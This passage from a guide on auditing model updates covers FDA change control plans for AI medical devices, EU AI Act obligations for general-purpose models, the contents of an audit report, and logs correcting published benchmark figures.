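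The same applies to behaviour that no accuracy score measures. By the triangle inequality, the total variation distance between the first and last versions is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. It can equal that sum if every update pushes in the same direction, but updates can also cancel out, so a long series of large changes may end close to where it began. Only a comparison with the reference can show whether the changes have accumulated or cancelled out.

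The deployer should keep the reference version working for as long as possible. Customers of a hosted model may have to rely on saved replies from it instead. They need enough of these to cover every class, and the current judge should rescore them along with the new version's replies, since the judge may have changed too. The deployer will eventually want a new reference, for example because the product's purpose has changed. They should make this decision explicitly and record the reason, since moving the reference after every release would bring back the original problem.

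### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve updates to a learned model in a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes as the plan describes, without a new submission.

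The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. They should be few enough, and specific enough, for the manufacturer to verify and validate each one, and the device should keep its intended use.
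2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. For each change, it gives the study design, the performance measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, compares the modified device with the unmodified one, and considers how the changes affect each other and what they do in combination.

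The manufacturer must test a modified version on data that represent the device's intended patients and are kept separate from the training data. The tests should cover the whole device, because retraining can damage functions that nobody meant to change. If a modified version misses an acceptance criterion, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer proposes a margin for its device, and the FDA, which sets no universal margin, reviews it along with the rest of the plan.

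One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects real emergencies at least as well as before. The manufacturer can put a retrained model into use if it meets both conditions. If the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance, it would need a new submission to offer this as a feature, because the plan did not include it.

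The procedure also limits accumulated drift, because the impact assessment has to consider all the planned changes together. The law also fixes the reference version for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, a competitor may compare its device only with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan.

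Such plans suit devices with a narrow purpose and measurable results. The intended use of a general chatbot is too imprecise for anyone to list every permissible change or every function that must stay the same. A shop could still write a plan for its assistant, since it knows what the assistant is for, but it would get less help with the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that regulators' documents on AI describe what developers must demonstrate, but not how to test a feature built on a language model.

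### Updates to general-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, and assess and reduce the risks.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that its original developer trains further counts as the same model, so the developer's duties carry over to each update. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

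A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, goes into more detail for models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to revise their safety report when a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. Neither the Act nor the code requires a class-by-class comparison with the previous version, so a developer could comply by assessing the new version alone.

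### What the report has to contain

A reader can judge an audit only if the report contains enough information to check the calculation and see where it might be wrong. The examples below are for the online shop.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model, date and time of use, system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings, for both versions and the fixed reference | "Both versions used the system prompt of 3 May" |
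| Classes and weights | The rules for assigning inputs, each class's share of use, and the source of those shares | "Account security: 20% of 5,000 requests sampled in April" |
| Samples | How the auditor chose the inputs, and the number of distinct prompts and runs in each class | "400 recorded requests, one run per version" |
| Judge error | Sensitivity and specificity for each version, and the number of human labels behind them | "Specificity 95% for the old version and 98% for the new, from 100 labels each" |
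| Results | Both versions' rates, the change with its interval, flips in each direction, and the same-version comparison | "Errors rose by 2 points (90% interval −0.3 to 4.3)" |
| Decision rule | Margins, vetoes, costs and intended changes, with the date on which the deployer fixed them | "Refund margin of 5 points, fixed on 1 May" |
| Gaps | Classes, languages, tools and attacks that the audit left out | "No requests in Portuguese and no live payments" |
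| Forecasts | Expected rates in real use, and the frozen graders and date for checking them | "Wrong refund amounts in 8% to 12% of requests, to be checked on 1 July" |

The table of results should include every class the auditor tested, because a reader who sees only the significant changes cannot account for how many tests were run. The report should also record abandoned or repeated tests and unresolved concerns. A reader of an audit of GPT-4o would have learned more from a note that several testers found the new version slightly off than from another favourable average.

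Corrections to published results need a dated log. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, early archived copies of its announcement listed a hallucination rate (how often the model invents facts) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that by 5:20 that afternoon the figure had fallen to 2%, and the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. Four other measures had also changed. OpenAI said the corrected numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. The correction also changed how the models compared, with Sol's rate going from 2.9 to 4.7 times Astra's even though the gap between them shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points. A reader who had saved the first version could not have told which settings had changed.

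The model's safety report is easier to follow because OpenAI (2026) includes a dated log of revisions. In an entry for 22 September, the company reports that it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly. In another, it reports that it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Those results let a later audit compare Astra with another model on the same tests.

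The forecasts should come with a plan in case they are wrong. For each important class, the deployer can name the rate that will trigger a return to the old version and the person with the authority to order that return. The old version has to remain ready until the check is complete. OpenAI still had the earlier GPT-4o when it needed to switch back, and even so the full return took about a day.
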